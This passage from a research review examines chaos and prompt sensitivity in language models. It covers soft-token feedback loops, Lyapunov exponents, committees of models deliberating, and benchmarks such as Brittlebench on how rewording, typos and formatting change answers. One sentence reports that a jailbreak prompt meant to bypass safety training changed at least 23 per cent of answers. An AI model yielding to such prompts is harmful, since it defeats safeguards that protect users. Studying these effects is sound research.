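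When a model rewrites a text repeatedly, longer texts are less likely to recur word for word. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) put 450 paragraphs through 50 rounds of rewriting with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0.7. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred exactly, though individual sentences often did. The effect of repetition also depends on the task. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that repeated paraphrasing can make texts more similar in meaning, whereas repeatedly asking a model to negate its own output can make them less similar.

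Conversations between models show a looser kind of convergence. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each response into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mainly differences of style and approach. The debates started close together, then moved towards regions characteristic of each model. Claude Haiku, for instance, commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, the runs returned to similar regions.

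Their numerical evidence that these regions are separate is weaker than it looks. For each model they divide the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final responses by the spread of the model's own, and they take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. If W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two groups and D is the distance between their centres, this score equals

1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

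which can't be below 1. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs and the plotted paths are better evidence that each model has habits it drifts towards.

Such habits are compatible with chaos, because orbits in a chaotic system can start far apart, settle into the same region and then move apart within it. Ko and Geiping's regions are broad enough to contain many different conversations, so we can't predict what either model will say next from the region alone. The paraphrase cycles are stronger evidence against chaos, at least in that task, because the wording itself nearly repeats and small edits don't stop the repetition.

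## Feedback loops in which chaos has been measured

In ordinary generation, the program passes only the chosen token to the next step, so most small differences disappear from the text at every step. Soft Thinking, a recent reasoning method, instead feeds back a weighted average of the vectors of the likely next tokens while the model reasons, so a small shift in the probabilities carries over into the next step. The argument that greedy text must repeat because it has finitely many states doesn't apply to this loop, so the loop could be chaotic in the standard sense. Jones found that a simplified version of it is often chaotic.

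### A loop without a choice of token

Jones gives the model a fixed prompt followed by a single input vector x. The model computes its logits, and softmax at temperature T turns them into a probability pₜ(x) for each token t. If eₜ is the vector for token t, the next input is

F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x) eₜ

If the model gives "it" a probability of 60 per cent and "there" 40 per cent, the next input lies 40 per cent of the way from the vector for "it" to the vector for "there". This average replaces x, and the calculation starts again from the same prompt. Nothing accumulates in memory, so x is the whole state. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, x has 896 components. The loop meets two of the conditions for chaos by construction, because its rule is deterministic and x stays bounded, as an average of token vectors can't leave the region they span. Only measurement can show whether x eventually repeats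 and whether small differences grow.

Jones varies the temperature and "steers" the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal state at every step. The main steering vector is the average difference between the model's internal vectors for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. The vector's meaning doesn't seem to matter, because steering in random directions produced about as much chaos. Steering isn't necessary for chaos, since temperature alone produced it in 11 of 14 models.

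### Why the chaos appears at middling temperatures

Suppose x moves by a small amount δ. The model's final vector then moves by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the whole network. In Qwen2.5-0.5B a token's logit is the dot product of that final vector with the token's own vector, so tokens whose vectors point along Jδ gain probability at the expense of the others. The average moves by

DF δ = (1/T) C J δ

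Here C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors under the model's probabilities, which measures how far apart the competing tokens' vectors are. (Models that use different vectors for input and output need a covariance between the two sets.)

When only two tokens compete, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the size of C/T is p(1 − p)/T times the squared distance between their vectors. If their logits differ by 1, p(1 − p)/T is 0.00045 at temperature 0.1, 0.21 at 0.5, 0.20 at 1 and 0.025 at 10. At low temperatures the leading token has nearly all the probability, so a nudge hardly changes the average, and at high temperatures the probabilities barely change with the logits. Small differences are most likely to grow at temperatures between these extremes.

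Jones proves that above a certain temperature the loop shrinks every difference, so every starting point converges to the same fixed point. But the proof assumes the largest possible stretch at every step, so it has the same weakness as the Lipschitz bounds. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it guarantees convergence only above a temperature of at least 2,700. In four long scans without steering, the chaotic temperatures ranged from about 0.63 to about 1.9, which includes the ordinary setting of 1. At low temperatures, theory rules out chaos only where the top token keeps a clear lead, because if two tokens are tied, C/T grows as the temperature falls.

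The transformer is also essential. If it passed its input through unchanged, and the input and output vectors were the same, every step would lower an energy-like quantity, so the loop could not cycle or become chaotic.

### Positive exponents, repeating windows and proofs

To estimate the Lyapunov exponent, Jones runs a second copy of the loop from a point 10⁻⁶ away, moves it back to that distance after every step and averages the logarithm of the distance's growth factor. A loop counts as chaotic if the exponent exceeds 0.001 and the state doesn't repeat within 32 steps. Chaotic loops appeared in the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families, including models with 70 billion parameters. Without steering, the largest exponents in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were between 0.30 and 0.88 per step. At an exponent of 0.5, a difference of one millionth grows to order one in about 28 steps.

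Such estimates can mislead in two ways. Some loops behave irregularly for a long time before they settle. In the most detailed scan, 30 per cent of settings counted as chaotic after 600 steps, but 49 of 192 loops sampled from them fell into a cycle within 100,000 steps. Rounding can also keep two copies apart and make the exponent appear positive, as happened in Jones's early runs of a 70-billion-parameter model. Changing the starting distance is one way to check for this, because an exponent produced by rounding rises as the distance shrinks, while a real one stays the same. Jones also calculated exponents from the derivatives for 448 sampled settings, and they agreed with the two-copy estimates to within 0.0041.

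The loop repeats in windows between the chaotic settings, as the logistic map does when its parameter is 3.83. In one window the most probable tokens repeat "is it" indefinitely, and in another they repeat "The existence", paragraph after paragraph. As Jones changed the steering strength, the second loop's period doubled from 3 steps to 6, 12, 24 and so on, with less change needed for each doubling. The ratio between successive gaps reached 4.6688. Theory gives a limit of 4.6692 for the logistic map and many similar systems.

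A loop with 896 components can resemble a map of a single number because small differences shrink in most directions. Jones measured the four largest Lyapunov exponents at three chaotic settings, and only one was positive at each.

For some repeating loops there is also proof. Jones used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain its true value, so rounding can't invalidate the result. He proved that the full Qwen2.5-0.5B loop has an attracting eight-step cycle at one setting, and both a two-step and a three-step cycle at another, where the starting point determines which text appears. There is no comparable proof for a chaotic loop. The evidence for chaos is long measurements that agree with one another, as it is for most claims of chaos in physical systems.

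A loop can be chaotic even when the text it produces repeats. At one setting, the most probable tokens followed the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 steps measured, while the Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step. The probability of the top token at the last position in the cycle varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating, and ordinary greedy decoding would discard this variation.

### What the chaos changes in texts and answers

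Jones took 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops and ran each twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the program grouped them into batches. In 190 of the chaotic loops, the two runs moved more than 1 per cent apart, at roughly the time predicted from their exponents, and in 173 the most probable tokens eventually differed. In 182 of the repeating loops, the two runs stayed within 1 per cent of each other, and the text differed in only 7. When Jones kept the size of the calculations fixed, the two runs of every loop matched bit for bit.

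This is the exponential amplification of rounding error that Karelin and colleagues assumed for language models in general. But in the coarser BF16 format, the two runs separated within a step or two at almost every setting, whether or not the loop was chaotic. An exponent therefore predicts reproducibility poorly in that format.

To see whether answers change too, Jones ran 256 school mathematics problems from GSM8K through Qwen2.5-7B, in batches of 16 and then of 8.

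| Procedure | Answers that changed with the batch size |
|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 2.3% |
| Soft Thinking | 21% |
| Soft Thinking, with the same recorded averages fed to both runs | 6% |
| Feeding back only the most probable token | 17.6% |

Feeding both runs identical averages removed most of the changes, so the feedback was carrying rounding differences forward. But the comparison between 21 and 2.3 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of continuous feedback, because feeding back only the top token gave a result that Jones couldn't distinguish from Soft Thinking's. Soft Thinking also worked badly with this model, getting only 22 to 30 per cent of the problems right, against 89 per cent for ordinary greedy decoding. Only 6.2 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong, so most of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

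The results are clearer for three reasoning models that answered 74 to 90 per cent of the problems correctly. Changing the batch size altered 14.5 to 28.9 per cent of their Soft Thinking answers and 10.2 to 21.5 per cent of their answers from ordinary sampled reasoning. In nearly all of these cases, at least one run had reached a length limit. When both runs finished in time, only 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers and none of 477 ordinary answers changed. Many of the changes may therefore come from cutting the reasoning off at different points, although runs are also more likely to finish in time on easy problems. With a longer limit, 8.6 per cent of one model's Soft Thinking answers and 17.2 per cent of its ordinary answers still changed.

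Jones also tested whether chaos predicts mistakes in ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 multiplications, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose soft-token loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after controlling for problem difficulty. Slight steering then switched 508 of 1,000 prompts between chaotic and non-chaotic loops. Accuracy was 0.36 percentage points higher with chaotic loops, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Knowing that a prompt's loop is chaotic therefore does little to help predict whether the model will answer correctly.

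Jones states that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system and doesn't claim that it is chaotic. Even Soft Thinking differs from the loop studied, because its context grows and its published version averages only the most probable tokens. But a longer memory made chaos more common in Qwen2.5-7B, which was chaotic at a third of the temperatures tested when it read only its latest average and at more than four fifths when it read its last 8 or 16. The more important difference is that ordinary generation chooses a single token at each step.

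### Separating the probe from the model

A loop's behaviour may reflect how the experimenter built it more than the model inside it. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes confusing the two for four months.

The experiment arranges tokens, for example 96, in a ring. The program visits each position in random order and replaces its token with one that the model samples based on the neighbours within a set radius. It runs two rings that initially differ in one token, using the same random numbers and visiting order for both. Where the neighbours match, the same random number picks the same token, so any difference between the rings comes from that initial difference.

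The growth rate of the number of differing tokens serves as a Lyapunov exponent, as it does for cellular automata, but the number can't grow much. In a ring of 96 tokens, it can increase at most 96-fold.

The ring froze at low temperatures. With the model Pythia-410M at temperature 0.02, the newline token filled 81 of the 96 positions. A sharp transition occurred at about 0.44, above which differences could persist. Its measured exponents matched those of a well-known class of transitions in physics. The result was precise and repeatable, but it depended on details of the set-up. Placing a start-of-text token before the neighbours cut the newline's share from 74 to 24 per cent, and increasing the radius from two tokens to three largely removed the effect. Models trained to fill in blanks, the task used in the ring, showed no transition.

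Vera Zúñiga concludes that the transition is a property of the probe. That seems slightly too strong, because GPT-2 Medium didn't collapse in the same set-up. Pythia's most probable choices usually led to the newline and stayed there, while GPT-2's led to many different tokens. The transition apparently needed both an artificial loop and a model that tends to settle on one token.

The proposed remedy is to vary the model while keeping the loop fixed, then vary the loop while keeping the model fixed, because a measurement that responds only to the loop gives no information about the model. The exponent was a poor way to compare models. It varied by only 0.051 across ten models but ranged from 0.122 to 0.804 when the radius and temperature changed, and repeating the experiment with new random numbers changed the models' ranking. It was more informative about a single model during training.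 In an unchanged ring, Pythia's exponent rose from −0.02 at step 256 to 0.19 at step 1,000, and it was positive in all 48 runs after it crossed zero.

Jones's results allow a partial version of this test. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, chaos appeared under all 19 prompts tried, including three that were just random vectors, and 5.9 to 14.9 per cent of the settings were chaotic, depending on the prompt. But the chaotic settings for each of the other prompts overlapped by only 1 to 37 per cent with those for the original prompt. Chaos therefore seems common in this kind of loop, but a temperature that is chaotic with one prompt may not be chaotic with another.

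The ring also differs from ordinary generation because it keeps rewriting its tokens, so a difference can disappear. When Vera Zúñiga changed a token in text generated the ordinary way by three Pythia models, the difference persisted in every trial, simply because the program never rewrote that token.

### Two coupled copies

Models increasingly read one another's output, which creates larger loops. Jones built the simplest case by giving each of two copies a mixture containing a share c of the other's output. A small difference between the copies then changes on average by a factor of (1 − 2c)e^λ per step, where λ is the exponent of a single loop. It shrinks if

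c > (1 − e^(−λ)) / 2

For a weakly chaotic loop with an exponent of 0.098, the formula predicts that 4.6 per cent mixing is enough to synchronize the copies, and in the experiment they synchronized at between 4.5 and 5 per cent. Another loop needed 12 to 15 per cent, rather than the predicted 8.9, because brief bursts kept driving the copies apart. With less mixing than the formula requires, many pairs stopped being chaotic and settled into a repeating exchange of different texts, so connecting two chaotic systems can make them more predictable.

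### Committees that drift apart

*Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) reports positive empirical Lyapunov exponents for committees of language models. In each committee, five models discuss a policy question for 20 rounds, and in every round each model states its preferences among three options as numbers that add up to 1. Shimao and colleagues repeated each discussion about 20 times at temperature zero and averaged the preferences within each committee. They then measured the mean distance D(t) between the repeats' averages at round t, and took the slope of ln D(t) over rounds 3 to 20 as the exponent.

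The table gives the results for one health-policy question. In the conditions with roles, one model acts as chair and the others speak for concerns such as welfare or security. The last two rows show what the same fit would produce if the distance didn't grow exponentially.

| Committee, or assumed growth | Fitted slope per round | Growth from round 3 to 20 along the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
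| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |
| Distance grows as √t | 0.051 | 2.4 times |
| Distance grows as t | 0.102 | 5.6 times |

A random walk, which spreads as √t, would give almost the same slope as two of the four committees, and steady linear growth would give a higher slope than any of them. So a positive slope over these rounds shows that the repeats moved apart, but not that they did so exponentially. A fivefold increase is too small to rule out these alternatives, unlike the ten-billionfold increase that can be followed in the logistic map.

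A random walk is plausible here because these committees ran on commercial servers. When Shimao and colleagues sent one prompt 20 times at temperature zero, the text and the stated preferences varied in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of trials. Each turn can therefore add a new difference, whereas a Lyapunov exponent describes how an initial difference grows or shrinks.

Another of their comparisons suggests that the fit begins too late. On an immigration question, the slope was 0.0838 at temperature zero and 0.0822 at 0.7, and they describe the typical distances after 20 rounds as indistinguishable. If the slope and final distance were the same, the distance at round 3, where the fit begins, must have been about the same too. By then, rounding differences had grown about as large as those from random sampling, so the fit missed the period when they were small.

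A revised version of the paper removed the server noise by running a committee of Qwen2.5-7B models on one machine, where exact repeats gave identical results. When the scenario was reworded in 20 ways that kept its meaning, committees still reached different recommendations. This is much better evidence of prompt sensitivity, though not of chaos. The paper describes the exponent as an empirical index of instability, and its comparisons between committee designs don't depend on the instability being chaotic. For example, when each member could see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the slope fell in all four scenarios tested.

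In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), who also worked on the earlier study, looked for the point at which such discussions split. They perturbed the activation vector at a late layer of one committee member while it chose a token. When the logit margin was small, the text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. When the margin was large, the text never changed in 2,560 trials, even with perturbations as long as the activation vector itself. Perturbations designed to narrow the margin changed the text in 43 per cent of cases, and those designed to widen it did so in 2.5 per cent.

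Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let 15 of the changed discussions run to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but preferences or the decision changed in only four, including three in which the final decision changed. Because they had selected these cases, three of 15 isn't an estimate of how often a changed token alters a decision. The results show the familiar pattern of near ties followed by a jump, and they say they are not claiming chaos in the long-run sense.

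### Discussions that settle

Other researchers describe groups of models that converge. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three agents diagnose diseases over five rounds, with each agent reading one neighbour's previous answer. They modelled agent i's probabilities xᵢ at round k as

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) − α[xᵢ(k) − xⱼ(k)] − βᵢ[xᵢ(k) − bᵢ]

where xⱼ is the neighbour's answer and bᵢ is a hidden "anchor", an opinion towards which the agent keeps drifting. The average β was about 0.34 to 0.36, so an agent without neighbours would close about a third of the gap to its anchor in each round. Two runs with the same anchors would converge at a similar rate.

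This rule is linear and pulls opinions together, so it can't produce chaos whatever data it is fitted to. A fit is therefore evidence of settling only if it predicts new runs well. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rule explained 44 per cent of the variation in round-to-round changes in runs left out of the fit, against about 5 per cent for simpler rules without a hidden anchor. For Qwen3-32B it explained 8 per cent, slightly less than the simpler rules. For gpt-oss-20b it did worse than always predicting the average change. Five rounds are too few to establish settling in general, and 20 are too few to establish chaos.

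Longer conversations also show a kind of convergence. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. In Ko and Geiping's own debates between different models, the models drew each other towards their usual styles, but not equally. Claude Haiku changed little and strongly influenced others, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

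A group can also converge on a bad answer. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group develops a shared bias once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold, which depends on their initial bias and the amount of noise. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can overturn models' individual preferences, and that such effects change nonlinearly with the number of agents. Results from committees of three or five may therefore not apply to larger groups.

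A feedback loop can settle and still be sensitive to its starting point. A committee might reach a firm decision every time but reach different decisions from nearly identical starts, if those starts lie on either side of a boundary between two outcomes. This happens in Jones's loop at one setting, where an unstable cycle lies between two attracting six-step cycles. Runs that start close to the boundary stay near the unstable cycle for a while before moving to one side or the other. During that time, the difference between them grows by about 26 per cent every six steps, a positive rate of 0.039 per step. A slope fitted to those steps alone would show clean exponential growth, but each run ends up in one of the two attracting cycles, and neither is chaotic.

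## How much answers change when a prompt is reworded or reformatted

Near ties and forking texts matter to most users mainly because they can change the final answer. Since 2023, researchers have given models the same test questions in several equivalent forms and compared the results. The first studies reported enormous differences. Later work traced much of this to how those studies marked the answers, but it also found that some edits really do make models perform worse, and that individual answers can keep changing while the average score stays the same.

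### The early findings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested how a prompt's layout affects accuracy when its words stay the same. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts by changing capitals, spacing, separators and the style of list numbering. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and measured the spread, which is a model's accuracy with the best layout minus its accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest, which is the figure people usually quote, was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions.

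Trying more layouts can only widen the spread, so Sclar and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. With 320 layouts of each task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Layout also affected which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one layout, it had a 14 per cent chance of losing by at least 2 points in another. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. No layout was good for every model, so using the same layout for all models doesn't make a comparison fair.

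Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues found in *State of What Art?* (2024) that paraphrasing instructions changed both the scores and the ranking of models. The study covered over 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, according to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Mizrahi and colleagues recommend averaging scores over many prompts to judge a model's robustness, but comparing models on their best prompts when choosing one for a product.

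In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) counted changed answers as well as measuring accuracy. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 11,000 questions from 11 tasks such as spotting sarcasm or bad grammar. Adding one space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, or about 5 per cent. The changes almost cancelled out, so accuracy fell only from 78.6 per cent to 78.5 or 78.4, a net loss of perhaps 10 to 20 correct answers.

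Some of those 500 changes may not have been caused by the space. Salinas and Morstatter set the temperature to zero to make the output deterministic, but a commercial server can still give different answers to identical prompts. They also measured only the final answers, not how a difference grows, so the "butterfly effect" in their title means only that a small change had a visible effect.

Prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates those examples. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a test of academic subjects with four options per question. Depending on the character, scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of the models they compared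 in first place by choosing the character.

GPT-4o's score varied most, by 45.6 points, from 78.6 per cent with "@" to 33.0 per cent with "?", which is not far above guessing. The question mark is an outlier. The average over all 30 characters was 69.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would be below 6. It may also not be a neutral separator, since a question mark after a solved example could make the example's answer look like another question. Telling Qwen which character separates the examples raised its score by 14.2 points.

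### How much of the effect comes from the marking

Many of these studies used likelihood scoring, which has little to do with what a user would read. The program takes the option with the highest probability as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. Suppose the correct option is B. With one template, the model's most probable next token is "B", and the method works. With another, the model would write "The answer is B", so nearly all the probability goes to "The", and the program compares four tiny probabilities for letters the model was unlikely to write next.

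In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. They scored the answers twice, once with the usual rules and once with another language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) that judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

When answers to the ARC-Challenge science questions were scored by likelihood, Gemma-2's accuracy varied between 25 and 90 per cent depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 percentage points. Rule-based scoring can be just as consistent if the rules are careful enough. For example, the standard marking program for the MATH benchmark recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and its results were about as steady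 as the judge's.

Model rankings also became more consistent. Hua and colleagues measured the average correlation between the rankings that different templates produced, where 1 means the same order every time. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to 0.90, but the 0.90 includes three commercial models that they couldn't score by likelihood. For the four open models included in both figures, the correlation rose to only 0.50.

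*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also finds that likelihood scores depend on how the answer options are phrased. Scoring each option by its most likely paraphrase narrowed the score gaps the paper examined by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the ARC tests.

This weakens the early evidence. Sclar and colleagues mainly ranked the options by likelihood. They found even larger spreads when they checked whether the model's output began with the expected answer, but that rule is also rigid. We can't tell how much of the 76-point spread would remain under a more sensible scoring method.

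### Steady averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation, but their own human check is a reason for more caution. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong for only 73 per cent of the 300 questions, so the template affected correctness for more than a quarter of them. The consistent share was 88 per cent for SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and 52 per cent for GPQA. Questions answered wrongly every time count as consistent even if the wrong answers differed.

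The two findings fit together, as Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show. Annotators found that 14 per cent of its answers there changed between right and wrong. Take a test with 1,000 such questions, 140 of them unstable, and suppose each unstable answer is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the number of correct answers is then

√(140 × ½ × ½) ≈ 5.9

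or about 0.6 percentage points. Hua and colleagues measured 0.5. An average that barely moves is therefore just what we should expect when individual answers flip independently, and it doesn't show that they are stable. A developer who wants to know a model's score can take comfort from the average, but a user who asks one question once cannot.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, October version) is the broadest recent test. It edits the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. Word-level edits add typos, delete small words such as "of", scatter extra spaces, or split and merge words. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added text gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. For the paraphrases, GPT-4o rewords the question.

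The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the six benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging edit in its category.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
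| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most points from the scattered spaces, and GPT-5 from typos. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings. GPT-5's loss from paraphrases is unlike the other results and is also uncertain. When the team resampled the six benchmarks, the 95 per cent interval was 0.7 to 12.4 points, so a few benchmarks may account for most of the loss.

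Taking the most damaging edit in each category makes the word-level column look somewhat worse, because that category has six edits and the others have three. The typos are also far more frequent than most people's, since the program by default gives each word a 50 per cent chance of one. A judge model still rated the edits most likely to do harm as preserving the information needed to answer in 99.8 per cent of cases, so they count as meaning-preserving changes, though not small ones.

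A single type of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. Even one swap between neighbouring models counts as a change, and two of the Llama models began less than 2 points apart. One such swap leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. Splitting words gave an average correlation of 0.88, equivalent to about two swaps, whereas padding with line breaks substantially reordered the models, giving an average of 0.63.

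Romanou and colleagues also divided the variation in correctness into parts due to question difficulty and prompt form. The prompt's share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because each prompt ran only once, so any random variation between runs is counted in the prompt's share. The shares also depend on which edits were made to the prompts, and harsher edits would raise them.

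Claude Opus 4.5 lost slightly less accuracy to typos, deleted words and extra spaces when asked to reason step by step before answering. Without reasoning, the edits lowered its accuracy from 92.00 to 89.21 per cent, a drop of 2.79 points. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 93.02 to 90.64 per cent, a drop of 2.38 points. The proportional increase in errors was almost the same, at about 35 per cent without reasoning and 34 per cent with it. The edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning itself, according to a judge model.

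The results were more erratic on tasks that call for longer answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6 to 1.8 per cent. The models had copied the broken spelling into their code, writing variable names like "numbe r", so programs failed even when their logic was sound. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, added text raised the same model's score by 11.8 points, while padding lowered Qwen3-32B's by 44.6 points.

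### How both studies can be right

Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and left the question intact, whereas the most harmful edits in Brittlebench damaged the question itself. When Romanou and colleagues only paraphrased, every model in the table except GPT-5 lost less than 1 point, which agrees well with Hua and colleagues' results.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in both studies. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may make a question easier to process by replacing unusual wording with standard wording. People's own rewordings could therefore affect answers more than either study found.

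Brittlebench has the scoring problem too. Its program accepts only an answer placed between two markers, and some of the largest losses look like failures to follow that format. When Llama 3.1 8B received solved examples and a prompt padded with quotation marks, it scored 10.7 per cent. Guessing would get roughly 20 to 25 per cent on tests with four or five options, so the model had probably stopped giving answers the program could recognize. That is still a failure for anyone whose software has to read the answer, but it doesn't mean the model has lost the knowledge.

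The same distinction applies to output formats. Salinas and Morstatter found that asking for a particular data format changed at least 10 per cent of predictions. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites newer work in which most closed models lost little or no performance when asked for a specific format. In that work, open-weight models lost more, but recovered most of it when they could reason first and format the answer afterwards.

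### Results for later models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in Brittlebench but no longer among the strongest available. They put one typo in each of 10 per cent of the words in questions from four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics. Hitting neighbouring keys lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent, a loss of 9.3 points, and swapping adjacent letters lowered it to 85.8 per cent, a loss of 5.0. The older GPT-4o lost 8.0 and 6.0 points, so the newer model was not clearly more robust to these typos.

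With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 started from almost the same accuracy but lost 14.7 points from mistyped keys, compared with 9.3 without it. Romanou and colleagues found the opposite in Claude, where reasoning helped slightly. The models, tests and typo rates all differ, so it remains unclear whether reasoning helps, but it can't be relied on as a general fix.

A problem with the mathematics results is that most of the failures on GSM8K came from damaged numbers, and a mistyped number can change the meaning of the question. If 15 becomes 51, the original answer is no longer correct. The size of the effect also varied between experiments. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, with mistyped keys in 10 per cent of words, Zhu and colleagues report a loss of 18 points in their main experiment, 5 in another with 500 questions and 38 in a third with 100.

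Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, avoided this by rejecting any edit that altered a number. The study applied paraphrases, spelling noise and layout changes at five levels of severity to 100 of the same school problems. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 98 per cent of the unedited problems correctly. With larger edits weighted more heavily, its accuracy was 96.5 per cent after paraphrasing and 98.9 per cent with spelling noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as steady. The small Phi-4-mini fell from 72 to 47 per cent under noise. However, these problems are easy for the stronger models, so few may have been close enough to the limit of their ability for an edit to change the answer.

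*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) tests models on questions with no correct answer. It asks what they would attend to first, for instance when rain starts to fall on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living subject first. This is again an average, so opposite changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

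### Whether the pattern looks chaotic

In a chaotic system, the size of the initial difference soon stops mattering. Two orbits of the logistic map separate completely after about 10 steps if they start 10⁻³ apart, and after about 33 if they start 10⁻¹⁰ apart. After that, nobody could tell from the orbits how close together they began. If rewording a prompt worked like this, a stray space should eventually change as many answers as a complete rewrite.

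In Salinas and Morstatter's tests of ChatGPT, larger changes to the prompt changed more answers. Adding one space changed about 5 per cent of them, a new output format at least 10 per cent, and a "jailbreak", a passage meant to bypass the model's safety training, at least 23 per cent. Most of the answers were short labels, so a small difference had little text in which to grow. GPT-5.4's larger losses with reasoning might be evidence of such growth, but the model could equally have misread a word at the start and reasoned correctly from the mistake.

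Accuracy also falls as typos increase. Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models, whose average accuracy fell steadily from 74 per cent on clean prompts to below 40 per cent when 30 per cent of words were misspelt. Changing only the starting point of a chaotic system does not change its long-run averages, so this fall is easier to explain as a loss of usable information than as chaos.

However, the amount of text changed does not reliably predict how much performance drops. A paraphrase may replace most of the words without hurting performance, while a one-letter typo can hurt it. Fillers such as "um" and "you know" made the prompts longer but had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization, as Liu and Chu did when they found that typos moved a model's vectors further than synonyms did.

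To test the mechanism, Zhu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on misspelt problems while restoring parts of the calculation from the correctly spelt (clean) versions. Restoring the clean token vectors recovered 56 per cent of the lost accuracy. Restoring only the clean attention pattern lowered accuracy further, because the model then attended to the right positions but those positions still held the wrong tokens. Restoring both recovered 71 per cent. Each condition had only 100 problems and the intervals are wide, and in Qwen3.5-9B even restoring both didn't reliably help.

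Some effects are irregular. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell fairly smoothly as they added typos, but went up and down as they added padding. In Su and colleagues' tests, the best and worst separators for GPT-4o were both ordinary punctuation, and nothing suggested in advance that one would lower the score by 45 points. Sadrieh found that particular pairings of template and question accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in individual results, so predicting a template's effect requires knowing the question.

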